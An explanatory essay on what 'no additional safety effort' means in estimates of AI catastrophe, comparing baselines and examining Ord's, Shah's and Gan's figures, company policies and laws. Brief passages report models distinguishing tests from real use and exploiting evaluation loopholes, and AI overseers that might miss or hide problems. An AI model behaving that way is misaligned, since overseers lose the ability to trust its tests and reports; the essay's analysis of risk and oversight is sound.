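# What Is Held Fixed in "No Additional Safety Effort" Estimates of AI Catastrophe

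## What does "no additional safety effort" mean in an estimate of AI catastrophe?

People who study AI catastrophe usually use the term to mean human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by artificial intelligence. Researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies regularly estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, defines p(doom) as a subjective probability, meaning one person's degree of belief, and adds that no standard method exists for calculating it. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so each estimator weighs arguments about how soon powerful systems will arrive, how hard it is to make them do what people intend, and how well companies and governments will cope.

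Estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists a confident 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. Some of this variation is disagreement about the risk, and some comes from people answering different questions. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a public tracker of such figures, warns that p(doom) "is not one quantity" because the entries differ in what counts as doom, over what period, and under what conditions.

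Differences over what counts as doom are fairly easy to spot. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as doom, but not a world where AI systems hold political power and still allow people a good deal of freedom in private life. If such rule were permanent, it would be an AI catastrophe in the sense above. When Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart and their co-authors surveyed AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

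Conditions are easier to miss, because they are often just a short phrase such as "by default", "on business as usual" or "without additional safety effort". Safety effort is everything people do to lower the risk, including technical research, company safeguards, law, oversight and coordination. Anyone who estimates the risk has to assume some level of future safety effort.

### Forecasts and conditional estimates

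A doctor might estimate that a patient with a serious infection has a 30% chance of dying if nobody treats it, but only a 2% chance of dying overall, because the doctor expects treatment to start this afternoon. The 2% is a forecast, an estimate of what will happen that accounts for the responses the estimator expects. The 30% is a conditional estimate, which describes what would happen if a stated level of effort held, in this case none.

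Estimates of AI catastrophe come in both kinds, and it can be hard to tell which is which. Cappelen and colleagues build p(doom) out of four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have goals that leave humans alone, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity dies only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. In one of their hypothetical examples, the four routes have a 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of working, so the risk is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%.

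The 48% already includes a prediction about safety effort, the 30% chance of a ban. If the same estimator assumes that no ban ever comes and keeps the other three chances as they were, the product becomes 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68%, although the estimator's view of the machines hasn't changed. The 68% still includes the effect of whatever work on goals and detection the estimator expects, so it is conditional on there being no ban but is otherwise a forecast.

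That mixture is common. In the title of the essay *P(doom|AGI) is high*, the vertical bar means "given", and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of things humans can do. The probability is conditional on somebody building AGI, but the notation doesn't specify what people do about safety in the meantime.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more explicit. Gan models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the model, the risk is 75% when the companies go at full speed and each devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, rather than deriving it from the model. Gan compares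 this with a 25% estimate of AI takeover by 2100 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, and points out that the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed race and the forecasters' figure does not. The two estimates may therefore not disagree, or may disagree by less than 50 points.

### Risk as a function of effort

Let e be a course of safety effort from now on, and let R(e) be the probability a given person would assign to AI catastrophe if effort followed that course. The course can be a schedule, such as "each year, companies spend what they spent in 2026", or a rule for reacting to events, such as "governments double their spending after every serious accident".

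Every headline number, the single probability that others quote from an estimate, is then R at a particular e. That e is the baseline, the course of effort that the estimate takes as given. Any "additional" effort is measured relative to this baseline.

A forecast fits the same scheme. Someone who is unsure which course the world will take can average over the possibilities:

forecast = P(e₁) × R(e₁) + P(e₂) × R(e₂) + …

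where P(e₁) is the chance that effort follows the first course, and so on. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026, comes with numbers of about this form. As Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports them, co-author Eli Lifland gives a 25% chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) if the leading companies race at nearly full speed, and a 72% chance under a verified international slowdown. Turned round, R is 75% for the race and 28% for the slowdown. Takeover of this kind is a narrower event than AI catastrophe, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but they serve to show the arithmetic. Someone who shared them, and who gave the race a 90% chance and the slowdown 10%, would forecast 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 28%, about 70%. The scenario's authors themselves give the race only 25% to 50%,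 and Lifland puts the plans in between at 50% to 60% risk, so a forecast on their odds should come out lower still.

The averaging formula above is exact only if the course of effort is not itself evidence of how dangerous the systems are. R(e) describes what would happen if effort followed course e, which differs from what one should believe on learning that it had. Suppose safety effort stays flat until 2035. One explanation is that AI systems behaved well and nobody saw a reason to do more, in which case the flat effort is mildly reassuring. Assuming that effort stays flat whatever the systems do provides no such reassurance. Defining e as a rule that includes people's reactions avoids most of this problem.

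The shape of R between its endpoints is mostly guesswork. Gan has one of the few published curves. In that model, when every company must put 5%, 10% or 25% of its computing power into safety research, the risk under racing is 75%, 67.5% or 53.6% respectively. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan treats safety research as building a stock of knowledge, where each further fixed amount halves the monthly danger from a system of given capability developed at a given pace. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much research each halving takes, so two people can accept the same equation and draw very different curves.

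More effort may not always lower R. In Gan's model, companies respond to safer technology by racing faster, which cancels part of the safety gain. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case where a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody demands a halt to development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. The physicist Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that practical work on making models behave also makes them more attractive to customers and investors, which speeds up the whole field. These are reasons to ask what kind of effort a baseline includes, as well as how much. Most estimators, though, expect R to fall as effort rises over the range that matters.

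### Five baselines

At least five different courses of effort can stand behind the phrase "no additional safety effort".

Under a zero-effort baseline, nobody does any safety work from now on. For example, every AI company disbands its safety team tomorrow, and no government or university takes up the work.

A frozen baseline keeps safety effort at its level on a stated date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were voluntary. A freeze at the end of 2025 would keep those plans as they stood and add nothing. The choice of date can matter a good deal. A freeze in August 2026, for example, would exclude the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of internal controls and outside audits that six companies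 signed on September 29, 2026.

With a trend baseline, safety effort keeps growing at its present rate. If the number of safety researchers now grows by 20% a year, it continues to do so whatever happens.

An expected-response baseline lets effort change as the estimator expects it to, including in reaction to new dangers, so R at this baseline is the estimator's forecast. For example, the estimator might expect governments to require licences for the most powerful systems after the first deadly accident.

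Finally, a one-group-removed baseline assumes that one named group does no further work while everyone else acts as expected. For example, a handful of charitable foundations might stop paying for safety research in January, while companies and governments carry on and perhaps fill part of the gap. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave an estimate of this kind in 2019, assuming no further work by longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-run future). The philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI, by contrast, already includes the responses he expects.

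A hypothetical researcher has one settled set of beliefs about AI, how much safety work helps, and how people will react. All of the following can be true of her at once.

| Baseline | How she might put it | Her risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort | "If all safety work stopped today" | 60% |
| Frozen at December 2026 | "If safety effort stayed where it is now" | 35% |
| Trend | "If safety effort kept growing as it does now" | 20% |
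| One-group-removed | "If the foundations stopped and everyone else carried on" | 15% |
| Expected-response | "All things considered" | 12% |

The largest figure is five times the smallest, even though her beliefs haven't changed. She could honestly label any of the first four "no additional safety effort." She could also use that label for the last if "additional" meant beyond what she already expects people to do.

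The order of the rows depends on her beliefs, and another person's order could differ. Someone who expects competition to push companies into cutting their safety teams would put the expected-response figure above the frozen one. The gap between her last two rows is small partly because she thinks others would replace some of the foundations' work.

Estimates can mislead when reported without their assumptions. If she reports her 35%, which assumes no additional safety effort, and a colleague with identical beliefs reports a forecast of 12%, an audience will wrongly think they disagree. If a much more worried colleague reports a forecast of 35%, the audience will wrongly think she and that colleague agree.

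### What "by default" leaves open

The usual phrases do little to show which row a number belongs to. The essay *P(doom|AGI) is high* calls doom "the default outcome" of AGI in its subtitle. "Default" can mean what such systems would do if nobody tried to shape them, which is the zero-effort baseline. It can also mean what happens if people keep using today's methods, or what will happen unless something surprising intervenes. The last reading is close to a plain forecast.

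"Business as usual" is also ambiguous. In climate policy, it typically describes emissions without new measures to cut them. AI companies already do a fair amount of safety work, so the phrase can hardly mean zero effort, but it is unclear whether it means the usual level of effort or the usual growth in effort. Governments usually tighten the rules after a disaster, and a reader could reasonably count that as business as usual too.

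The phrase "on the current trajectory" suggests a trend baseline, since a trajectory has a slope. But speakers often mean the trajectory of AI capability, which leaves the level of safety effort unspecified. Hamamoto describes the racing plan in *AI 2040* as racing on "as we are now", and the plan's own definition still includes spending at least 1% of resources on safety. None of the scenario's authors gives this path better than even odds. They consider it the most likely single course, but not a substitute for a forecast.

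Press coverage tends to further confuse forecasts with conditional estimates. Semafor described *AI 2027*, the same group's earlier scenario, as a prediction of "what will happen if AI progress continues unchecked". The words "what will happen" suggest a forecast, but "if" makes the estimate conditional, and the phrase leaves unclear which checks are missing.

### Two uses of one number

The ambiguity matters because people use these figures both to predict what will happen and to argue that society should do more. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority, but argues that such figures are guesses without the grounding that public policy needs. An unstated baseline can mislead even readers who trust the guess. Someone who takes the invented researcher's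 60% for a prediction overstates the danger she sees by a factor of five. Someone who concludes from her 12% that safety work can wait underestimates the danger of waiting, because the 12% depends on that work getting done.

Nielsen rejects "probability of doom" altogether after hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own choices didn't affect the outcome. Stating R(e) together with its baseline answers much of that complaint because it makes those choices explicit. It also shows which figures are needed to argue for more work. The drop from 60% to 12% is the researcher's estimate of how much all safety effort together reduces the risk. A new grant or law would add to the effort already expected, so the case for it depends on how far below 12% it would bring the risk.

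## Which parts of today's safety effort could be held fixed?

Safety effort has no single level to hold fixed. It has many parts, including company promises, statutes, and the safety work that AI systems now do themselves, and anyone who freezes "today's effort" has to choose what stays constant for each one. That could be its amount, its share of some larger total, its growth rate, or the rule by which people adjust it to events.

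### One budget, frozen in different ways

A hypothetical AI industry spends 100 a year on safety and 2,000 on making its systems more capable, so safety spending is 5% of capability spending. Capability spending then doubles every year for three years.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Safety as % of capability spending, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability spending | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | – |
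| Safety frozen in money | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.6% |
| Safety frozen as a share | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 5% |
| Safety growing 50% a year | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 2.1% |

Each of these safety budgets could count as "carrying on as now", yet by year 3 the largest is eight times the smallest. In the bottom row, a trend baseline, safety spending more than triples but falls by more than half relative to capability work.

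A rule for reacting to events is harder to put in a table. Suppose companies now spend 100 on safety, double their spending after each serious accident, and otherwise keep it constant. After three years, they would be spending 100 if there had been no accidents and 800 if there had been one each year. An estimator who holds this rule fixed therefore also has to say how many accidents to expect before the amount of spending is known.

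Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on how safety work lowers the risk. If the main job is watching AI systems in use, and there are eight times as many systems to watch, a constant budget provides an eighth as much for each one. If the main job is learning how to build systems that reliably do what people want, a constant budget keeps adding to what researchers know, and 100 a year pays for another 300 of research over three years. Gan's two models reflect this difference. The main one holds the share of computing power constant, while the companion paper treats research as an accumulating stock. That stock would stop growing only if researchers quit altogether, which is the zero-effort baseline.

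### Company teams and commitments

Much safety work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems. These companies rarely publish how many people or how much computing power they devote to it, and some of it is also ordinary product development, so the amount to be held fixed is unknown. Their published policies are easier to specify as of a given date, though they can change.

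Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026.

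When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case it could make to other companies and governments. It also said that safety had gained little traction in federal politics, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to build. Its example was a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organization RAND calls meeting that standard "currently not possible".

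Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, 2026, makes delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

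An estimator could hold Anthropic's safety policy fixed in at least two ways. The first is to assume that Anthropic keeps the protections it switched on in May 2025, which mainly address chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources, and adds none as its models improve. The second is to assume that Anthropic keeps following the policy's rule, under which it might stop work for a year or carry on at full speed, depending on what its rivals did. The estimator would then have to forecast the rivals' behavior to know what the rule would require.

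It's also unclear how long any version of the policy will last. Its changelog lists nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened oversight; in April, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to approve the outside experts who review its risk reports. Anyone who expects revisions to continue at this pace can't assume that the July text will describe what Anthropic does in 2029.

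A frozen baseline can include more effort on a particular item than a company goes on to promise, although people usually read it as the pessimistic case because they assume real effort will grow. For example, a baseline that froze company commitments on February 23, 2026 would include the pause commitment, but one frozen two days later would not.

Targets raise a smaller problem of the same kind. Alongside its policy, Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap, whose targets it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them by April 2026. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones for running those projects. Holding the original list fixed would include the launch but leave out the work that followed.

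The White House accord of September 2026 is hard to hold fixed because its requirements are still taking effect. On December 3, the six companies that signed it and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, although the accord sets no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

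Holding "today's effort" fixed could reasonably mean freezing what companies were required to have in place on December 5, which would leave the auditors out, or what they had promised by then, which would bring the auditors in on schedule. How much the risk differs between these readings depends on how much power the auditors turn out to have.

### Laws in force and bills that have not passed

The text of a statute stays the same until a legislature changes it, so statutes look like the easiest component to hold fixed. But what the text requires of companies can change a good deal in the meantime.

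Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among these risks. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand access to a model for testing, require safety measures, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that the company withdraw a model from the market.

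In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical talks with companies, rather than fines, as its first tool of choice, and remarks that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". If an estimator holds only the law fixed, the AI Office can still use fines whenever it wants. Holding the Office's current practice fixed as well means assuming that it will keep preferring talks, however dangerous the models become.

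Staffing also matters. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the number of advanced models grows and the staff doesn't, each model gets less scrutiny under the same law.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for their most advanced models, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the law sets up a way to report critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections.

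New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes a similar duty. The framework must cover a list of topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds and how it handles the risk of a model getting around human oversight, but the company largely chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Holding the statute fixed therefore leaves companies free to strengthen or weaken much of what they must comply with.

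The RAISE Act can also apply to more companies without being amended, as more of them pass its thresholds. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much wider than AI catastrophe, since it includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

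Penalties illustrate the difference between freezing an amount and freezing a share. New York caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers cut these caps from $10 million and $30 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The European cap is 3% of annual revenue. If a company's annual revenue grew from $10 billion to $80 billion over three years, the largest European fine it could face would rise from $300 million to $2.4 billion, while New York's cap on a repeat violation would stay at $3 million.

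Legislators have passed some laws that don't yet apply. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a freeze in December 2026 includes it if the baseline is "laws enacted" and excludes it if the baseline is "laws in force". The EU has such rules too. In July 2026 it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Those rules have little bearing on AI catastrophe, and the obligations that do, which cover the largest general-purpose models, kept their original dates.

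A frozen baseline should exclude bills that haven't passed, but an estimator who includes expected responses has to give them some weight. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that had been put forward by early December. All three would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

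Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% without a proposed law and 20% with it, and gives the bill a 40% chance of passing. Her frozen estimate, which leaves the bill out, is 30%. Her forecast is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20%, or 26%. The forecast is four points lower because she thinks Congress might pass the bill, and the two figures would be equal if she thought it had no chance.

Some government action doesn't depend on a statute. Hashim and colleagues say that a second bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. An estimate would include that approach if it held government practice fixed, rather than only laws, even though a later administration could abandon the approach without a vote.

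### Government testing and outside funding

Several governments run institutes that test advanced models. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan and South Korea now have their own. An estimator could hold fixed an institute's staff, the number of models it tests, or its access to them. If the staff stays the same but the number of models triples, testers have a third as much time for each.

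Repeating the same tests isn't enough to keep the level of protection constant either. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has a related problem with its biology tests. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high, and by the time the company finishes a longer laboratory study, more powerful models are available. An institute that ran exactly the same tests in 2029 as in 2026 would be making the same effort but would probably catch less.

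Foundations and public bodies pay for a good deal of the safety research done outside companies. Reliable totals are hard to find, partly because funders define "AI safety" differently. Even if the total were known, "no additional funding" could mean that yearly funding stays the same or that funders make no new grants. Suppose a foundation has promised $30 million over three years, in yearly payments of $10 million. If its yearly funding stays the same, it pays another $10 million in the fourth year, but if it makes no new grants, it pays nothing that year.

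A fixed safety budget doesn't necessarily support a fixed number of people. If researchers' pay rises by 10% a year, a budget that covers 100 researchers today will cover only 75 in three years. Such raises are plausible because AI companies compete for the same people.

Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers will share the operating costs of the state's new AI oversight office, so their payments will grow if the office grows. An estimator who holds this cost-sharing rule fixed still needs to estimate how large the office will become.

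### Safety research done by AI systems

AI systems now do part of the safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. Anthropic's roadmap, for example, includes keeping central records of all its critical development work and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees or other AI systems.

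The choice of what to freeze matters most for the use of AI in safety work. An estimator could freeze either the computing budget for this work or the model that does it. Freezing the budget would be more natural, because companies could still use their best available model. If the model were frozen, the systems of December 2026 would go on overseeing increasingly capable successors, and companies would be using each new model for everything except safety, which would be a strange policy.

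However, a frozen budget no longer buys a fixed amount of work. If the cost of having AI do a given research task halves every year, the safety budget that stays at 100 in the spending example pays for eight times as much AI research by year 3, even though it has fallen to 0.6% of capability spending. Capability researchers benefit from the same fall in cost, so safety research does not catch up. As before, whether the risk falls depends on whether safety is more like solving a problem or more like monitoring a growing number of systems.

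More AI labour may also improve safety less than its quantity suggests. Casper and Mindermann warn that when companies hand oversight to AI, human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. Eight times as many checks would add little if the system doing the checking misses the same problems as the system it checks, or hides them. An estimator who counts AI work as safety effort has to decide how far to trust it, and two estimators could disagree about that even if they agreed on every budget figure.

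### Which "today"?

Holding safety effort fixed also requires a date, because "current levels of safety effort" has described very different situations since people began publishing these estimates.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences | 9 (0.3% of all papers) | 101 (1.5%) | over 900 (about 8%) |
| People working full-time on AI safety | no sound count | about 400 (in 2022) | about 1,100 (in 2025) |
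| Company frameworks for the most capable models | none | the first, Anthropic's, with its pause commitment | 12 companies published or updated one in 2025; the pause commitment is gone |
| Laws in force aimed at severe risks from the most advanced models | none | none | EU and California, with New York to follow on January 1, 2027 |

The top two rows are rough, because an AI classifier picked out the safety papers and the headcounts are estimates that depend on who counts as a safety worker, but they are good enough to show the scale of the change. Somebody who assumed in 2019 that safety effort would stay at that year's level was assuming about nine papers a year at these conferences and no binding rules. The 2026 level is far higher in every row, although one row also includes the loss of a pause commitment.

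An estimate that assumes "the current trend" continues also needs to specify how effort is measured, because different measures grow at very different rates. Headcount grew from about 400 to 1,100 in three years, or roughly 40% a year. Conference papers on safety rose from 48 in 2022 to 370 in 2024, nearly tripling each year. If both rates continued for three more years, the workforce would grow less than threefold, while the number of papers would grow more than twentyfold. The growth in useful work is probably closer to the growth in headcount, since some of the rise in papers may come from researchers applying the word "safety" to work they would have done anyway.

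The headcount also grew unevenly. Technical researchers doubled from about 300 to 600, while people working on policy and other non-technical questions went from about 100 to 500. Freezing the field in 2022 would therefore keep it three-quarters technical, compared with a little over half in 2025. The mix could matter as much as the total to an estimator who values good regulation more than another research result, or the reverse.

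Whether safety's share of AI is growing depends on how it is measured. Its share of conference papers has risen more than 25-fold since 2019. But Casper and Mindermann report that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy. A safety workforce growing by 40% a year quickly falls behind revenue growing at that rate. Someone who wants to freeze safety's share as of December 2026 would have to say whether they mean its share of research papers, staff or money.

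## What did Toby Ord and Rohin Shah hold fixed in their estimates?

Two of the best-known estimates of AI risk are both about 10%. In his March 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. A few months earlier, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, had put the chance that AI would turn out safe at about 90%, which leaves about 10%. The two estimates have different baselines, and both men have explained theirs in enough detail to show how much they differ.

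### Ord's 1 in 10

Ord's figure is one row in a table of risks for the coming century. He puts nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and all the risks together at 1 in 6. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia. He thinks an AI system that took control might well keep people around because they would interest it, but they would no longer decide their own future.

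Ord explained his 10% estimate in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He gave a 50% chance that somebody builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which multiply to 10%. The 50% is in line with surveys of AI experts and of the public. For the 20%, he pointed to the people trying to align AI with human values, who find the work extremely difficult and are "not that hopeful about it".

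It's hard to see where safety effort enters this calculation. Ord says elsewhere in the interview that he assumed people would respond to the danger when he made his estimates, so part of the 80% chance of keeping control presumably comes from work that nobody had done by 2020. He doesn't say how large that part is.

He does warn in the book that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. The essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject. It also notes that Ord never specifies which dangers count as "unaligned AI". He mostly describes a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse, and it is unclear whether the 1 in 10 estimate includes those.

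### One bullet or two

Ord told his interviewers that 1 in 6 is "not a business as usual estimate". If people kept mostly ignoring these risks while technology grew more powerful, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He compares business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in six chambers. He expects humanity to remove one bullet before pulling the trigger, and thinks a serious effort could remove both.

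In the book, business as usual means that concern about the risks, and the resources devoted to them, stay where they are "today". That meant about the end of 2019, when Ord could no longer change the text. Anyone who now quotes the 1 in 3 as the risk "if we carry on as we are" is therefore describing a world without the company safety frameworks and AI laws that exist now.

Ord was less definite in the interview. Arden Koehler asked whether business as usual meant extrapolating roughly what people do now, without much more effort, rather than doing nothing at all. Ord agreed, which rules out a zero-effort baseline. But extrapolating could mean a constant level of effort or constant growth, and a moment later Ord himself mentioned both possibilities as an example of how unclear such conditions are. Safety work was tiny in 2019 and growing fast, so a baseline that kept effort at its 2019 level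 would be very far from one that continued the growth within a decade or two.

Neither the book's passage on business as usual nor the interview gives a business-as-usual estimate for AI alone. Doubling Ord's 1 in 10 for AI wouldn't reliably give one, because the doubling of total risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3 doesn't determine AI's share. If AI and the other risks are independent, a total of 1 in 6 with AI at 10% leaves about 7.4% for everything else, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.926 is about 1/6. The total could then rise to 1 in 3 with different increases in AI risk and the other risks.

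| Which risks grow on business as usual | Implied risk from AI alone |
|---|---|
| Only the risks other than AI | 10% |
| AI and the others in the same proportion | about 21% |
| Only AI | 28% |

If the 50% chance of building such systems stays the same, the last row requires the chance of losing control to them to rise from 20% to 56%. Ord expects people to respond to both AI and engineered pandemics, so neither extreme fits what he says. About 1 in 5 is a fair guess at what he would have said, but it is a reader's guess and shouldn't be quoted as his estimate.

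### Why Ord prefers a forecast

Ord gives two reasons for leading with the forecast. In the interview he argued that a probability normally means one's best guess at how likely something is to happen, whereas it is much less clear what a guess conditional on "certain trends" is about. In the book he worried that business-as-usual figures would mislead people by overstating the chance that a catastrophe actually occurs. Labeling the figures clearly would solve the second problem, but it wouldn't make the condition more definite.

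Ord recognized that forecasting a risk is also awkward for an author who is urging people to reduce it, because the author has to guess how many readers will follow the advice. He was also unsure which number to emphasize, and suggested that "maybe the headline figure should be one in three", because that is how much risk humanity could remove if it really tried. That figure would measure what all further effort together could achieve, and it covers every existential risk, not just AI.

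### The response Ord was counting on

Ord expected the response to come mainly from events. He thought that as AI and biotechnology matured, their power would become impossible to ignore, and near misses would alert people to the danger. He hoped that those already worried about the risks would persuade others even sooner. But he also thought that if some developers put the danger at 50%, others at 20% and others at 2%, those with the lowest estimate would be the most likely to go ahead, especially under commercial or military pressure.

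The Covid pandemic, which spread widely in Britain and the United States just as the book came out, was a partial test of whether near misses make people take risks more seriously. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord called it a warning shot that had produced less of a response than expected. Countries united against the threat for a few months and then split along familiar political lines, and spending on defenses against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. This is evidence against the mechanism he had relied on, at least for pandemics.

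Governments had reacted faster to AI. Within 16 months the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments had each set up a safety institute. But the race to build advanced AI had spread from specialist labs to some of the world's largest companies. Ord called the overall picture for AI mixed and said none of his estimates had moved very far.

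That government activity needn't have lowered the 1 in 10, because the figure already assumed that people would respond. On an expected-response baseline, new safety effort lowers the estimate only if it is larger or more effective than the estimator expected. Ord makes this point in the book when he writes that humanity could bring the risk below his estimates by outperforming his expectations.

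Ord attributes some of the fall in climate risk to people cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and some to evidence that extreme warming was less likely than scientists had feared. For AI, the new institutes are an example of the first kind of change, and the shift from game-playing systems to language models is closer to the second. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, and they aren't inherently agents pursuing a goal, so the danger looks somewhat different from the one Ord described in 2020. An estimate with safety effort frozen at 2019 would reflect the second kind of change but not the first.

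### Three wordings of Shah's 90%

Shah gave his number offhand in an August 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, transcribed in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Interviewer Asya Bergal asked how likely it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%. He then objected that 90% felt far too confident when nobody can predict the future, but settled on it anyway.

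AI Impacts reworded the question when it published the transcript that October, with a summary at the top. Bergal (2019) reported the number the same day in a short blog post, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, using a third wording.

| Where the 90% appears | Whose further effort is taken away | What has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The question in the interview | "us", doing safety research "or something like that" | Things go well |
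| The AI Impacts summary | Current longtermists | AI does not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" |
| The blog post by Bergal | Nobody is named | AI systems are safe |

Shah uses "adversarial optimization" to mean that an AI system is trying to achieve one thing while humans want another, which brings them into conflict. The summary is by far the most specific of the three. Someone who read only the blog post could reasonably take the 90% to mean that Shah thought AI would probably be safe even if everyone stopped working on safety.

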